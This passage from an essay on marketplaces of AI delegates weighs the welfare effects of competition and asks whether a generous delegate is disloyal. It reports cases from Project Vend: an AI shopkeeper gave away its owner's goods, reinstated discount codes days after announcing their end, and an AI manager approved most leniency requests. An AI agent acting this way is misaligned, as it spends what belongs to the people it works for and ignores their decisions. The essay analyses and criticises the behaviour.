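With competition, two shops check her proofs during a trial, and each spends 5 on the work. The first check is worth 8 to her, but the second is worth only 1 because it finds little that the first missed. She picks one of the shops. Bonds and inspections keep its delegate honest all season, so she and the shop each gain 3 per order. But to meet one of her dates, the shop delays another theatre's order, and that theatre loses 4. For simplicity, the table leaves out the cost of the bonds and inspections.

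| Change caused by competition | Two shop owners | Theatre manager | Other theatre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest dates on seven orders | −14 | +21 | 0 | +7 |
| Proof check by the chosen shop | −5 | +8 | 0 | +3 |
| Proof check by the losing shop | −5 | +1 | 0 | −4 |
| Delay to the other theatre's order | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| **Total** | **−24** | **+30** | **−4** | **+2** |

The share of honest orders has risen from 0 to 100 percent, but the total gain is only 2. If the other theatre had lost 7 from the delay instead of 4, the total would have been −1. The designer could raise the total from 2 to 6 by having shops promise the proof check in a binding contract and carry it out only if chosen, which would avoid the wasted second check.

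The total also gives every loss equal weight, which a designer may not want. The owners lose 14 because they can no longer profit from false promises, and few people would count that as a harm the marketplace should avoid. The other theatre, however, did nothing to deserve its loss and had no say in the deal.

Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each set of rules, like the documents that AI companies release with their models. The card would describe what the rules require, how they performed in tests and what safety failures occurred. It could also include a balance like this one.

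### Whether a generous delegate is disloyal

The owners paid for proof checks that they may never have approved. One could object that a delegate that is generous with its principal's money is disloyal. An employee who gave away the shop's paper to be popular with customers would not be competing in altruism, because the paper belongs to someone else.

AI agents have done something similar. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an AI agent that ran a small shop in the company's office gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. An employee later questioned the discount for Anthropic staff, since they were nearly all of the shop's customers. The agent then announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

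In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had another AI agent manage its AI shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. An owner who wants to limit generosity should therefore set a single budget for discounts, refunds, credits and free work.

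Owners may not notice what their delegates give away. In Project Deal, the stronger model sold the same items for $2.68 more on average than the weaker one, and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. The weaker model was a worse bargainer, not a more generous one, but owners would have the same trouble detecting generosity. A designer should calculate owners' losses from the deals instead of asking owners whether they are satisfied.

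A principal can gain from having a delegate that others want to deal with, which answers the objection. In the earlier contest where the manager's chance of choosing each shop is proportional to its gift, both delegates give 5 and each owner keeps 5 on average. An owner whose delegate gave nothing would get nothing, so giving serves the owner's interests.

This reply holds if the gift increases expected winnings by more than it costs and the owner collects those winnings. It fails if the delegate serves somebody else's interests. A software company that earns a fee on every order might design its delegates to win orders whatever the cost to the owner. A delegate that spends 5 to win an order worth 3 earns the company its fee and costs the owner 2.

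The reply also applies to one owner at a time. In equilibrium, competition reduces each owner's expected payoff from 17.5 to 5.5. Neither would gain by withdrawing, because an owner who withdrew would get nothing, but both would be better off if the marketplace had never introduced the competition.

Some principals want their delegates to be generous, so profit can't be the only test of loyalty. One participant in Project Deal told his agent that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". An agent that gave his colleagues a good price was doing what he asked, but offering the same price would have been disloyal to another participant, who told his agent to negotiate hard.

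The objection is much weaker against honesty. Honesty also costs the owner money, but loyalty to him does not require his delegate to deceive customers. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its models to be helpful to the people they work for and to society, while avoiding deception. A marketplace could make a similar distinction by requiring every delegate to be honest and letting owners decide how generous theirs may be. The print shop's owner could then let his delegate spend up to 5 on free work during a trial, or nothing. Either way, the delegate would have to tell the manager if the press was full on Friday.
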